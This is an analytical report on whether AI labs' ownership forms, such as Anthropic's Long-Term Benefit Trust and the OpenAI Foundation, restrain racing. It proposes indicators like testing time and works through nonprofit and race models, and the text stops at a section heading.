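# Measuring racing behavior across AI labs with different ownership forms

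## Racing, ownership forms and the labs being compared

AI labs, the organisations that train the most capable AI models, differ widely in who owns them. OpenAI started as a nonprofit. Anthropic is a company with a public purpose in its charter, Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, and Elon Musk's xAI belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. Some founders chose an unusual form partly because they hoped a lab without ordinary owners would face less pressure to race its rivals by rushing out models or skimping on safety tests.

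Evidence can support or weaken that hope. Suppose two labs are about equally capable, one controlled by a charity and the other by ordinary shareholders, and a competitor announces a better model. If the charity's lab races less, an outsider should see it keep to its usual testing schedule while the other lab cuts a few weeks from its own.

### What counts as racing

Racing means moving faster, or taking fewer precautions, than a lab otherwise would, because rivals are close. Ranking labs by their number of releases can therefore mislead. A lab with plenty of chips and good automated tests might release a model every two months, and would do the same with no competitors. Another lab may release only once a year because it lacks the chips or researchers to go faster, yet be racing as hard as it can, having dropped half its safety tests to narrow the gap.

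The quantity to measure is how far a lab's precautions fall when a rival draws near. Some made-up numbers show why this differs from asking which lab is the most careful. Suppose Lab A tests each model for 60 days when it has a comfortable lead and for 40 days when a rival is level with it, while Lab B tests for 25 days and 23 days. Lab A is more careful in both situations, yet it also races more. If *P* stands for the level of precaution, racing is

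*R* = (*P*(rival far) − *P*(rival near)) / *P*(rival far)

which comes to 33% for Lab A and 8% for Lab B. The question about ownership is whether *R* is smaller under some ownership forms than under others.

Rival labs are now rarely far apart. Arbel and Tokson (2026) observe in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the labs change places on the leaderboards every month. If a rival is nearly always close, an outsider has to rely on smaller changes in the gap, such as those in the weeks around a competitor's launch.

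Motive is harder to establish. Arbel and Tokson, two law professors who write mainly about competition between the United States and China, distinguish ordinary competition, in which they think developers would still take time to test, from a race, which they think erodes safety. They add that talk of a race can put real pressure on a lab or just give it an excuse. A lab that would have cut its tests anyway can blame its competitors, but by the definition above it is not racing. A lab's own explanation for a cut is therefore weak evidence of its motive, and the timing of the cut relative to a rival's moves is somewhat better evidence.

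### The claim on profits and the power to appoint directors

A company's owners normally have a claim on its profits and the power to appoint and remove its directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. Ownership form covers both of these rights, which AI labs have separated to an unusual degree.

A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody can take its surplus as profit, and its board usually picks its own successors. A capped-profit company, the form OpenAI adopted in 2019, gives investors returns up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and anything above that goes to the nonprofit that controls the company. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. It has no cap on profits. The duty to balance does not determine who appoints the directors, and under Delaware law, which governs both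 OpenAI and Anthropic, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty. A PBC with ordinary shareholders might therefore behave much like any other company.

The remaining forms are more conventional. A division of a listed company depends on its parent, which takes the profits, sets the budget and can replace the division's head. In a founder-controlled listed company, the public can buy most of the shares, but the founder keeps a class of stock with extra votes. Multiple share classes are common in technology. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a count by the finance professor Jay Ritter in which 15 of the 31 tech companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. A privately held firm belongs to its founders and a limited number of investors, and it usually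 publishes much less about itself.

These labels overlap. Alphabet is a listed company whose two founders still hold about half of the votes, and Anthropic is now both a PBC and a listed company. It seems more useful to ask who profits from each lab and who can replace its directors.

People with little more than a financial stake in a lab can undo a decision that its board had the formal power to make. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts how OpenAI's board, whose directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who held valuable equity.

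### How Anthropic divides control

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement of any large lab. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure that a US company files before it sells shares to the public, dates from 26 October and sets out five classes of stock:

- Class A is what the public buys. It carries a claim on profits and one vote per share.
- Class N carries the same claim on profits and almost no votes. Its holders are mostly business partners, Amazon and Google among them.
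- Class F is a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. A company whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders holds it.
- Class T is also a single share, and lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust is a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company.
- Class E goes to employees other than the co-founders and votes only on certain limited matters.

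The last three carry no claim on profits. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust controls four of the seven board seats. The founders' share of the vote normally decides the other three, so the public decides none. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) warns against adding the founders' and the trust's powers together as if they were percentages of one vote, because the founders control general shareholder resolutions and the trust controls most of the board.

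Each continuing founder has one vote inside the founders' company, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Lichtenberg adds that if most of them cannot agree, the Class F share follows the split among Class A holders, and that issuing new stock cannot dilute it. The Class F share eventually lapses, unlike the trust's share, which has no expiry date. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* says this happens after 90 consecutive days with fewer than three founders left in the company, followed by a 450-day transition. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* puts the delay at about three years, but the first account is more specific and so probably more reliable.

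For racing, the board matters more than shareholder resolutions because it can replace the chief executive. The trust elects directors, so on paper it is the stronger check. But NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself and has to work through those directors, and Popular AI reports that the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Replacing directors is a slow way to influence a decision about testing that a lab may make in a few weeks. The trust could still have an effect if management anticipates its objections and acts accordingly, though an outsider would have trouble seeing that.

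The Los Angeles Times column considers the founders' control nearly impregnable and finds it unclear what would happen if the trust's directors tried to correct them. The blogger thezvi reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust protects much better against outside investors than against Anthropic's leadership and staff. He also describes it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees Lichtenberg lists fit that description: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

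The founders also have a financial stake in the company. Their Class F share has no economic value, but each of them holds roughly 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion in shares at that price.

### OpenAI and the other labs

OpenAI's structure is simpler. Since its restructuring in October 2025, the business has been a PBC, OpenAI Group, under a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation. At that point the Foundation held about 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation has control regardless of its shareholding because it alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, a safety committee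 of the Foundation can halt the release of a model, and the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security questions.

That gives the Foundation more direct power over a release than Anthropic's trust has. The weakness is that nearly everyone on the Foundation's board also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so most of the people who could remove the company's directors were directors themselves.

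Two of the seven labs in the table, OpenAI and Anthropic, are mission-bound, meaning that a nonprofit, trust or public-benefit charter has formal power over the business.

| Lab | Ownership form | Who controls the board | Main source of money | Stock market listing (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | OpenAI Foundation | Microsoft, SoftBank and other outside investors | None |
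| Anthropic | Listed PBC | Long-Term Benefit Trust (four of seven seats); co-founders (the rest) | Outside investors, including Amazon and Google; public shareholders | Nasdaq, since 19 November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Division of a listed company | Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half of the votes | Alphabet's earnings | Through Alphabet |
| Meta | Founder-controlled listed company | Mark Zuckerberg | Meta's advertising revenue | Nasdaq |
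| xAI | Subsidiary of a founder-controlled listed company | SpaceX, under Elon Musk | SpaceX | Through SpaceX, since June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Privately held firm | Liang Wenfeng, its founder | High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund | None |
| Mistral | Privately held firm | Its founders, alongside outside investors | The chip-equipment maker ASML and venture capital funds | None |

The evidence behind the rows varies in quality. Anthropic's row is based on its S-1 and reports of the listing. The xAI row relies on press coverage. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) dates SpaceX's listing to June, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts SpaceX's offering, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic, where power is spread over seven people. The other rows describe arrangements that were public by late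 2025. Funding rounds since then may have changed the details, especially at OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which don't have to publish anything like an S-1 while they stay private.

The labs are also less separate than they look in the table. Google's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, according to The Tech Portal, so Alphabet gains when either Google DeepMind or its competitor does well. Anthropic has also committed to pay Google $114.5 billion for computing and SpaceX's AI subsidiary $120.5 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times column. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments total about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, and that it has $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. Commitments of this size create pressure to make sales, regardless of who elects the directors.

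### What an outsider can measure

On the day of the listing Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and deployment of its models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident in their safety. He added, in remarks that appear in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. That is close to a promise not to race, and outsiders can check it, and the wider hope about ownership, against six indicators. If ownership matters in the way the founders of mission-bound labs hoped, each should show something specific:

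- Release cadence is the time between a lab's successive major public model releases. Mission-bound labs would shorten it less than other labs do after a rival's launch.
- Testing time is the number of days between a near-final model becoming available to safety testers and its public release. It would stay steadier at mission-bound labs when a competitor is about to release.
- Reports of compression, meaning a cut in testing time or effort compared with the lab's own earlier practice, would come less often from mission-bound labs' staff and outside testers.
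- Compute growth is the increase in the computing power a lab buys or rents. Mission-bound labs would match rivals' expansion plans less closely.
- Safety share is the fraction of staff, computing power or money that goes to safety work, under a stated definition. It would hold up better at mission-bound labs as competition tightens.
- Costly delays are cases where a lab holds back a finished model and loses revenue or position by it. Mission-bound labs would accept more of them, including when a rival already sells something equivalent.

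Testing time and costly delays fit the definition of racing most closely, since both concern precautions and an outsider can often compare them with the date of a rival's move. Delays need careful interpretation, because a lab may keep a model from the public while its own staff use it (internal deployment) and so give up less than it appears to. Compute growth fits the definition least closely of the six measures. A lab may buy more chips because a rival did or because its customers want more than it can serve, and an outsider can't tell which from the order alone.

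## The view that ownership form restrains racing

On this view, labs race mostly because someone stands to get rich by winning. If nobody with power over a lab profits from coming first, and its directors are free to choose safety, the lab should take fewer risks when a rival catches up.

OpenAI expressed this view in its 2018 Charter, written while it was still a nonprofit: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, which directors normally owe to their company and its shareholders. After OpenAI took on investors, it defended the cap on their returns in similar terms. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the cap exists "so that we aren't incentivized to attempt to capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophic. Anthropic puts more weight on what its directors are free to do. Amodei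 told TIME in 2024 that Anthropic mostly runs like a normal business, but that "we're able to do the right thing" when a decision affects outsiders who never consented to it.

The view relies on three mechanisms, and a lab can have one without the others.

### No owner gains personally from being first

The theory behind this mechanism comes from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann. In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), he argued that a nonprofit is defined by a ban on distributing profits to the people who control it. It may earn a surplus but has to spend it on its purpose. The ban is useful when buyers can't judge what they are paying for. Someone who donates to a famine charity, for example, can't check how much food arrived. The people running the charity would be tempted to send less if they could keep the money saved, and the ban makes that temptation much weaker.

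The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer turned this into a model in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001). Their founder cares about money but also dislikes shortchanging customers. In a for-profit firm she keeps every dollar she saves by cutting quality. In a nonprofit she can only spend it on perks, such as a nicer office, which are worth less to her than cash. Let *d* be the value to her of one dollar of surplus (1 in a for-profit firm, less in a nonprofit), *b* the value she puts on one more unit of quality, and *c′*(*q*) the cost of that unit. She raises quality until

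*d* × *c′*(*q*) = *b*

With a lower *d* she stops later, so quality is higher. Customers who understand this will pay a nonprofit more, so even a founder who wants money might choose to start one.

Safety testing seems to fit this view well. A customer can tell within a day whether a model writes decent code, but not whether the lab spent three days or three weeks checking if the model helps people build biological weapons. The system card, which reports a model's safety tests, helps only somewhat because the lab writes it.

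Suppose the first week of testing costs a lab $10 million in lost sales, the second $20 million, and so on, and that the person in charge would give up $40 million of her own money for each extra week. If she is the sole owner, she tests for four weeks. If she manages a nonprofit and a dollar of its surplus is worth only 50 cents to her, she tests for eight. If a rival then catches up and doubles the cost of each week of delay, the owner cuts testing to two weeks and the nonprofit manager to four. The nonprofit still tests for twice as long, but both labs have halved their testing, so *R*, the fraction of precaution that a lab gives up when a rival is near, is 50% for each.

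So the theory predicts that labs will be more careful, but not that they will race less. A cap on returns could, in principle, also reduce racing. Investors who have already reached the cap gain nothing more by beating a rival, so a rival getting closer gives them no extra financial reason to hurry. But OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so the cap would have mattered only after enormous success. The company removed it in its 2025 restructuring.

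The model has two other limits. A low *d* has no effect if the person in charge doesn't value safety at all (*b* = 0). The model also assumes that buyers care about the hidden quality and will pay for it, but much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people who never bought it.

At today's mission-bound labs, many people close to release decisions have money at stake. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would lower their *d* to about 0.2, though someone who wants to fund good causes may value the donated money nearly as much as the money they keep. Anthropic has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Other investors and employees keep ordinary incentives. The trustees have no financial stake, but they don't set release dates.

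### Directors may lawfully put safety above returns

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, illustrated the second mechanism to Boston 25 News with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers said the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, refusing would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a PBC would have had more than shareholders' interests to weigh. Anthropic's directors weigh its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

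For example, a rival might launch a strong model while Anthropic has one nearly ready, and Anthropic's safety staff might ask for six more weeks, which would lose some large contracts. If a shareholder complained, the directors could answer that the law required them to balance his returns against the danger to everyone else. He couldn't easily claim surprise either, because according to NDTV Profit, the filing includes a warning that the public-benefit purpose could lead Anthropic to delay or abandon opportunities at shareholders' expense.

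The PBC form probably changes less here than in the Twitter case. Delaware courts rarely second-guess any company's directors over a business decision such as a release date, if the directors informed themselves and acted in good faith. Alphabet's board could defend the same six-week delay as protection for its reputation. The extra freedom a PBC gives directors matters most when the safer choice plainly costs shareholders money they will never get back.

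### An outside body can replace the directors

The third mechanism gives people without a financial stake the power to remove directors, because directors who are allowed to choose safety can still choose profit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds this power at Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation holds it at OpenAI. If management proposed skipping some tests and the directors approved, the trust or foundation could object and replace enough directors to change the majority. The new board could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Ideally, management would drop the proposal because it knows this would happen.

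The trust's four-to-three majority on the board is less secure than it looks. Boston 25 News reports that the trust elects three directors by itself. It also nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using an exemption to seat Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister. In a dispute, the trust could replace three directors but would probably need the founders' cooperation to replace the seventh. Gadinis doubts that the trust could always remove a majority of the board.

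Its protection against investors is much stronger. The Standard reports that once the founders' special voting share lapses, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. Public shareholders would then have to win elections over several years to replace even the directors they are allowed to choose.

### Effects on rivals

OpenAI's Charter went beyond the lab's own restraint and included a promise about competitors. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project." It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

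No other commitment by a lab targets racing as directly as this clause. The pressure to cut corners is normally greatest when a rival is about to win, which is when the clause would have had OpenAI stop competing. A company that owes its shareholders a return could hardly make such a promise. But the clause left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and close enough, and an organisation in a race has a strong incentive to conclude that its rival is neither.

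Keeping the promise might also have been legally risky. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the prospect of US antitrust scrutiny can deter labs from cooperating even when cooperation is beneficial. His concerns include agreements to restrict output and to divide up markets, and a deal in which one lab stops competing with another resembles both.

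The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer include the promise to step aside for a safer project (Euronews, 2026). Altman wrote that month that the answer to the lure of AGI was to share the technology broadly, so that nobody holds all the power. The nonprofit had formal control both when OpenAI made the promise and when it omitted it from the new principles, so ownership form didn't protect the commitment that depended on it most.

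Anthropic has a different argument about rivals, the "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes it as getting AI companies to compete on safety. A responsible lab at the frontier adopts a good practice and attracts staff and customers with it, which pushes competitors to copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when candidates accept a job because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Ownership matters because the first lab to adopt a practice may lose money on it, and ordinary shareholders might not allow that.

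The best public evidence for this view is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a pledge not to release models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards. TIME notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind later released similar policies. They may have been copying Anthropic, but governments were asking for such policies around the same time.

Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for the leading lab and that "being ahead also accelerates the field." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's race to the top also pushes others to race towards superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He adds that a lab can raise standards from second place. Amodei accepts this in a footnote but thinks the effect is weaker.

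The race to the top is also in tension with the nonprofit theory. Rivals copy a practice when recruits and customers notice it, but nonprofit ownership is supposed to protect what customers can't see, such as how long a lab tested a model. Rivals should therefore feel strong pressure to copy published policies but little pressure to match testing time, and racing does much of its damage by shortening tests.

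### What the view predicts

These arguments make the predictions for the six indicators more specific, and they suggest which results would count against the view.

| Indicator | What a mission-bound lab should do when a rival draws level | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Release cadence | Keep to its planned dates | Launches brought forward to answer a rival's |
| Testing time | Cut it by a smaller fraction than other labs do | An equal or larger percentage cut, even from a longer starting point |
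| Reports of compression | Produce few, and have directors act on them | As many as at other labs, with no visible response from the board |
| Compute growth | Unclear: capped returns favour slower growth, and the race to the top favours keeping up | Little, in either direction |
| Safety share | Hold it steady | A fall while other labs hold theirs |
| Costly delays | Accept delays that lose sales | Delays only when they cost little |

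If there is a race to the top, other labs should adopt a mission-bound lab's precautions some months after it does. This copying would make the view harder to test, because the labs would end up looking alike and a comparison between them would understate the effect of ownership form.

### Unused powers and unenforceable duties

Critics can point out that a power may not restrain anyone if it is never used. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in October 2026, shortly before the listing, one of the four board seats that the trust fills was vacant, and the chief executive could break any resulting tie. The vacancy may only mean that a search is taking time, but it hardly suggests that the trustees are in a hurry to use their votes.

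The natural defence of this view is that the trust deters managers from cutting tests. Suppose managers gain *G* by cutting tests, lose *L* if the trust steps in, and put the chance of that at *p*. They cut only if *G* is greater than *p* × *L*. An empty record of interventions fits both a high *p*, where managers leave the tests alone, and a *p* of zero, where they shorten them. The evidence therefore has to come from the lab's conduct when a rival is close, because that is when *G* is large. Outsiders can't estimate *p* from the rules, because the trust agreement isn't public. loops presumes that the agreement lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman probably lowered *p* everywhere.

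Amodei's defence is that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The usual example is its decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. The 2022 case is also weak evidence that ownership form in particular restrains racing, because TIME presents the decision as Amodei's and doesn't suggest that a director or trustee had to make him take it.

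The other main objection is that outsiders can't enforce a PBC's duty. TIME found it unclear in 2024 whether the public could sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting safety. Delaware's statute is fairly clear that it can't, because directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Shareholders can sue only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. At a valuation of $2 trillion, 2% would be $40 billion, so Anthropic's listing made such a suit possible for far more people. Winning would still be hard, since directors meet the standard if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in the Boston 25 News article that people immersed in Silicon Valley may sincerely believe whatever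 they are doing is good for humanity.

OpenAI is more exposed to outside enforcement, because the OpenAI Foundation is a charity and state attorneys general supervise charities. Anthropic has no equivalent.

Defenders can accept most of this and answer that the duty was meant to protect directors who choose safety, not to force the others to choose it. That reading of the law is reasonable, but it makes any restraint depend on who the directors are. Gadinis instead argues that a listed company has to disclose more and face more questions, which he thinks could restrain Anthropic as much as anything in its corporate structure. Disclosure would help outsiders check some of the indicators, but it would apply equally to Alphabet and Meta, and securities law doesn't require any of the three to publish how many days it tested a model.

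## The view that competition overrides ownership

On this view, competition can prevent a board from being careful even when it wants to be and is legally free to be. A lab has to keep up with its rivals because the chips, researchers and money it needs to stay at the frontier go to whoever has the best models. A charity that fell six months behind would lose them as surely as a listed company would, so the owner's intentions make little difference.

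Felstead writes that OpenAI and Anthropic, whatever their stated missions, are private companies with an incentive to beat competitors and gain market share. He treats the resulting race as a collective action problem in which all the labs would be better off if they all took more care, but each expects to lose out by doing so alone. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of new AI models, lists both intense competition and ineffective corporate governance as features of the industry that make large-scale harm more likely. People who accept this diagnosis will expect little from changing one lab's owners and will want a rule that binds every lab.

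### Chips, staff and capital

A model earns most of its money while it is new. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter before its filing came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A six-month pause could cost Anthropic less than 80% of its revenue, because customers would keep paying for its older models if nobody offered anything better. But a competitor usually would, since none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long, and models that anyone can download for free trail the best paid ones by only about four months.

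Investors respond quickly too. Anthropic's growth fell from 145% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third, and its estimated valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October. thezvi attributes the slow quarter largely to models that compared badly with OpenAI's. Anthropic's stock market listing could add to this pressure. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted in June that analysts might judge Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, even if Anthropic had made the right decision. Public shareholders can't replace Anthropic's directors, but they can sell their shares, and a falling share price makes it harder to raise money and to pay staff in stock.

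Pay matters because a few researchers are in enormous demand. Felstead cites a report that Meta hired one Apple engineer with a pay package worth more than $200 million.

Anthropic also gets much of its computing power from its competitors. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that the big cloud companies, which sell their own AI models, could favour those models in pricing or access to computing capacity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX's AI subsidiary alone should reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Payments of that size don't fall when a model is late.

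Anthropic's mission gives it another reason to keep up with competitors. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a safety-first company, but believed they had to build advanced models themselves to lead on safety. If they are right, Anthropic would lose its influence on safety as well as its customers if it fell behind.

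All this makes delay costly, but a rich lab can afford some of it. thezvi puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a six-week delay cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue over that time, it would lose roughly $0.8 billion. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could absorb many such losses, even with large commitments falling due. The argument from resources is therefore weak for a single delay of a few weeks, but much stronger for a lab that delays every model, because customers, staff and investors would learn to expect it to be behind.

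### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reduced the argument to a small mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

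When μ = 2, for example, a team with a capability of 1.4 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.9. A weaker team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.2 scores 1.0 and wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. A higher μ makes the race safer because capability then matters more relative to skimping on safety.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter who causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how bad a rival's victory seems. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

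Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is less odd than it sounds, because a lab may know its budget and staff very well without knowing how hard the remaining problems are. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find that *s*, imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ.
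- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and a disaster is now more likely in those cases by ε. It loses ε/*n*.

The teams settle where the gain equals the loss, since none of them can then do better by changing its own safety level:

*s* = μ/(*ne*), or 1 if that is smaller

With five teams, μ = 2 and *e* = 0.8, this comes to 2/(5 × 0.8) = 0.5. A team with no competitors would choose 1, so competition halves the precautions even though every team wants to avoid a disaster.

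The number of teams affects safety as much as their enmity does. With four teams instead of five, safety would be 0.625. Someone who founds a fifth lab to make AI safer therefore first makes the other four less careful. Enmity would have to fall from 0.8 to 0.64 at all five labs to bring safety back to 0.625.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), again up to a limit of 1, so weaker teams take larger risks. If every team knows every capability, only the leader's margin over second place, Δ, matters. The leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, because at that level the second team could win only by taking so much risk that it would rather let the leader succeed. With the same five teams, their formulas give about a 60% chance of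 disaster in both cases, compared with 50% when no team knows any capability, including its own.

The case in which everybody knows everything probably resembles today's market best, since rivals can test each other's models on the day they come out. It also describes racing directly, because the leader takes fewer precautions as its rival gets closer. But enmity (*e*) mostly doesn't affect *R*, the fraction of its precautions that a lab gives up. If a lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2, a leader with *e* = 1 cuts its safety from 0.4 to 0.2, and a leader with *e* = 0.5 cuts it from 0.8 to 0.4. *R* is 50% for both. As in the model of nonprofit ownership, the better owner makes the lab more careful without making it race less. *R* falls below 50% only when *e* is below 0.4, because the leader then chooses complete safety at the larger lead, and *R* reaches zero at *e* = 0.2.

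### How a mission can raise enmity

Ownership affects the race through *e*, which it could raise or lower. Some of a lab's enmity comes from the money it loses when a rival wins, and a ban on profits or a cap on returns should reduce that part. The rest comes from what people at the lab think the rival would do with its success. Staff who joined because they believe AI will decide humanity's future may fear the wrong lab winning far more than a shareholder does. A shareholder can also own part of the rival. Alphabet, an ordinary listed company, has a stake in Anthropic, so it may have less enmity towards Anthropic than a nonprofit would.

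In these terms, OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and assist it was a promise to set *e* to zero towards that rival. A lab that sees its competitors as reckless or power-hungry will find such a promise hard to keep, even if it has no shareholders.

Fear that a rival will cause an accident is different from enmity, because everyone in the model values a disaster at 0. It can still lead a lab to cut corners. Suppose, with the same payoffs and μ = 1, that a lab with no enmity faces a rival that keeps its safety at 0.5 whatever happens. If the first lab chose complete safety, it would win only one time in eight. Its best choice is a safety level of about 0.83, which lets it win more than one time in five, and its wins are much safer than its rival's. So a lab with nothing to gain personally would still give up about a sixth of its precautions to make it more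 likely that the more careful lab wins.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on aims or merging teams. Felstead draws on their model to recommend that labs test each other's AI systems, pool computing power for safety work and agree to pause development if a system crosses a danger threshold. None of these steps requires a lab to change its owner.

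### When one lab changes, its rival moves too

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, so their paper doesn't cover the case where only one lab gets a better owner. This report's own calculation, below, applies their payoffs to two labs, A and B, with μ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities.

If both labs have *e* = 1, the formula gives each a safety level of 1/(2 × 1) = 0.50. Now suppose a new ownership form halves A's enmity to 0.5 while B stays the same. Let *d* be A's safety minus B's. A wins only if its capability exceeds B's by more than *d*, which happens with probability (1 − *d*)²/2. If each lab makes its best choice given the other's, then

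*s*A = (1 − *d*)/2 + *s*B/2

*s*B = (1 − (1 − *d*)²/2)/(1 − *d*)

Since *d* = *s*A − *s*B, the first equation gives *s*B = 1 − 3*d*. Putting that into the second gives 7*d*² − 10*d* + 1 = 0, so *d* is about 0.11.

| Enmity | A's safety | B's safety | A's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| A 0.5, B 1 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 40% | 28% |
| Both 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 0% |

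B became more careful, although nothing about B had changed, because it could win with less risk against a less aggressive opponent. A's safety rose by 0.28, but an outsider who compared the two labs afterwards would find a gap of only 0.11 and might mistake that for the effect of ownership. This interference, where one lab's ownership affects its rivals' behavior, will make comparisons between real labs harder to interpret.

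The table can also be read in reverse. Suppose two labs start with *e* = 0.5 and complete safety, and the people who control one of them come to see a rival's victory as a disaster. That lab's safety falls to 0.68, and the other's falls to 0.78 in response. A change of ownership could have this effect if the new owner were a foundation with a strong sense of mission.

These numbers are evidence against the strict version of the view, in which any lab at the frontier must copy its rivals. The labs choose different levels of safety, and A's decision to take more care by itself nearly halves the chance of disaster. If A had several rivals instead of one, each would probably respond less to A, because they would still be racing each other.

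Proponents of the competition view can fairly reply that A now wins only 40% of the time. A can tolerate that in a single race. But if the winner of each race gets more of the chips, staff and capital for the next one, A gradually becomes unable to compete, and B no longer has a careful opponent to respond to. Anyone who then measured the remaining frontier labs would find only labs that had raced, whatever their owners had wanted.

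### What Anthropic tells investors about competition

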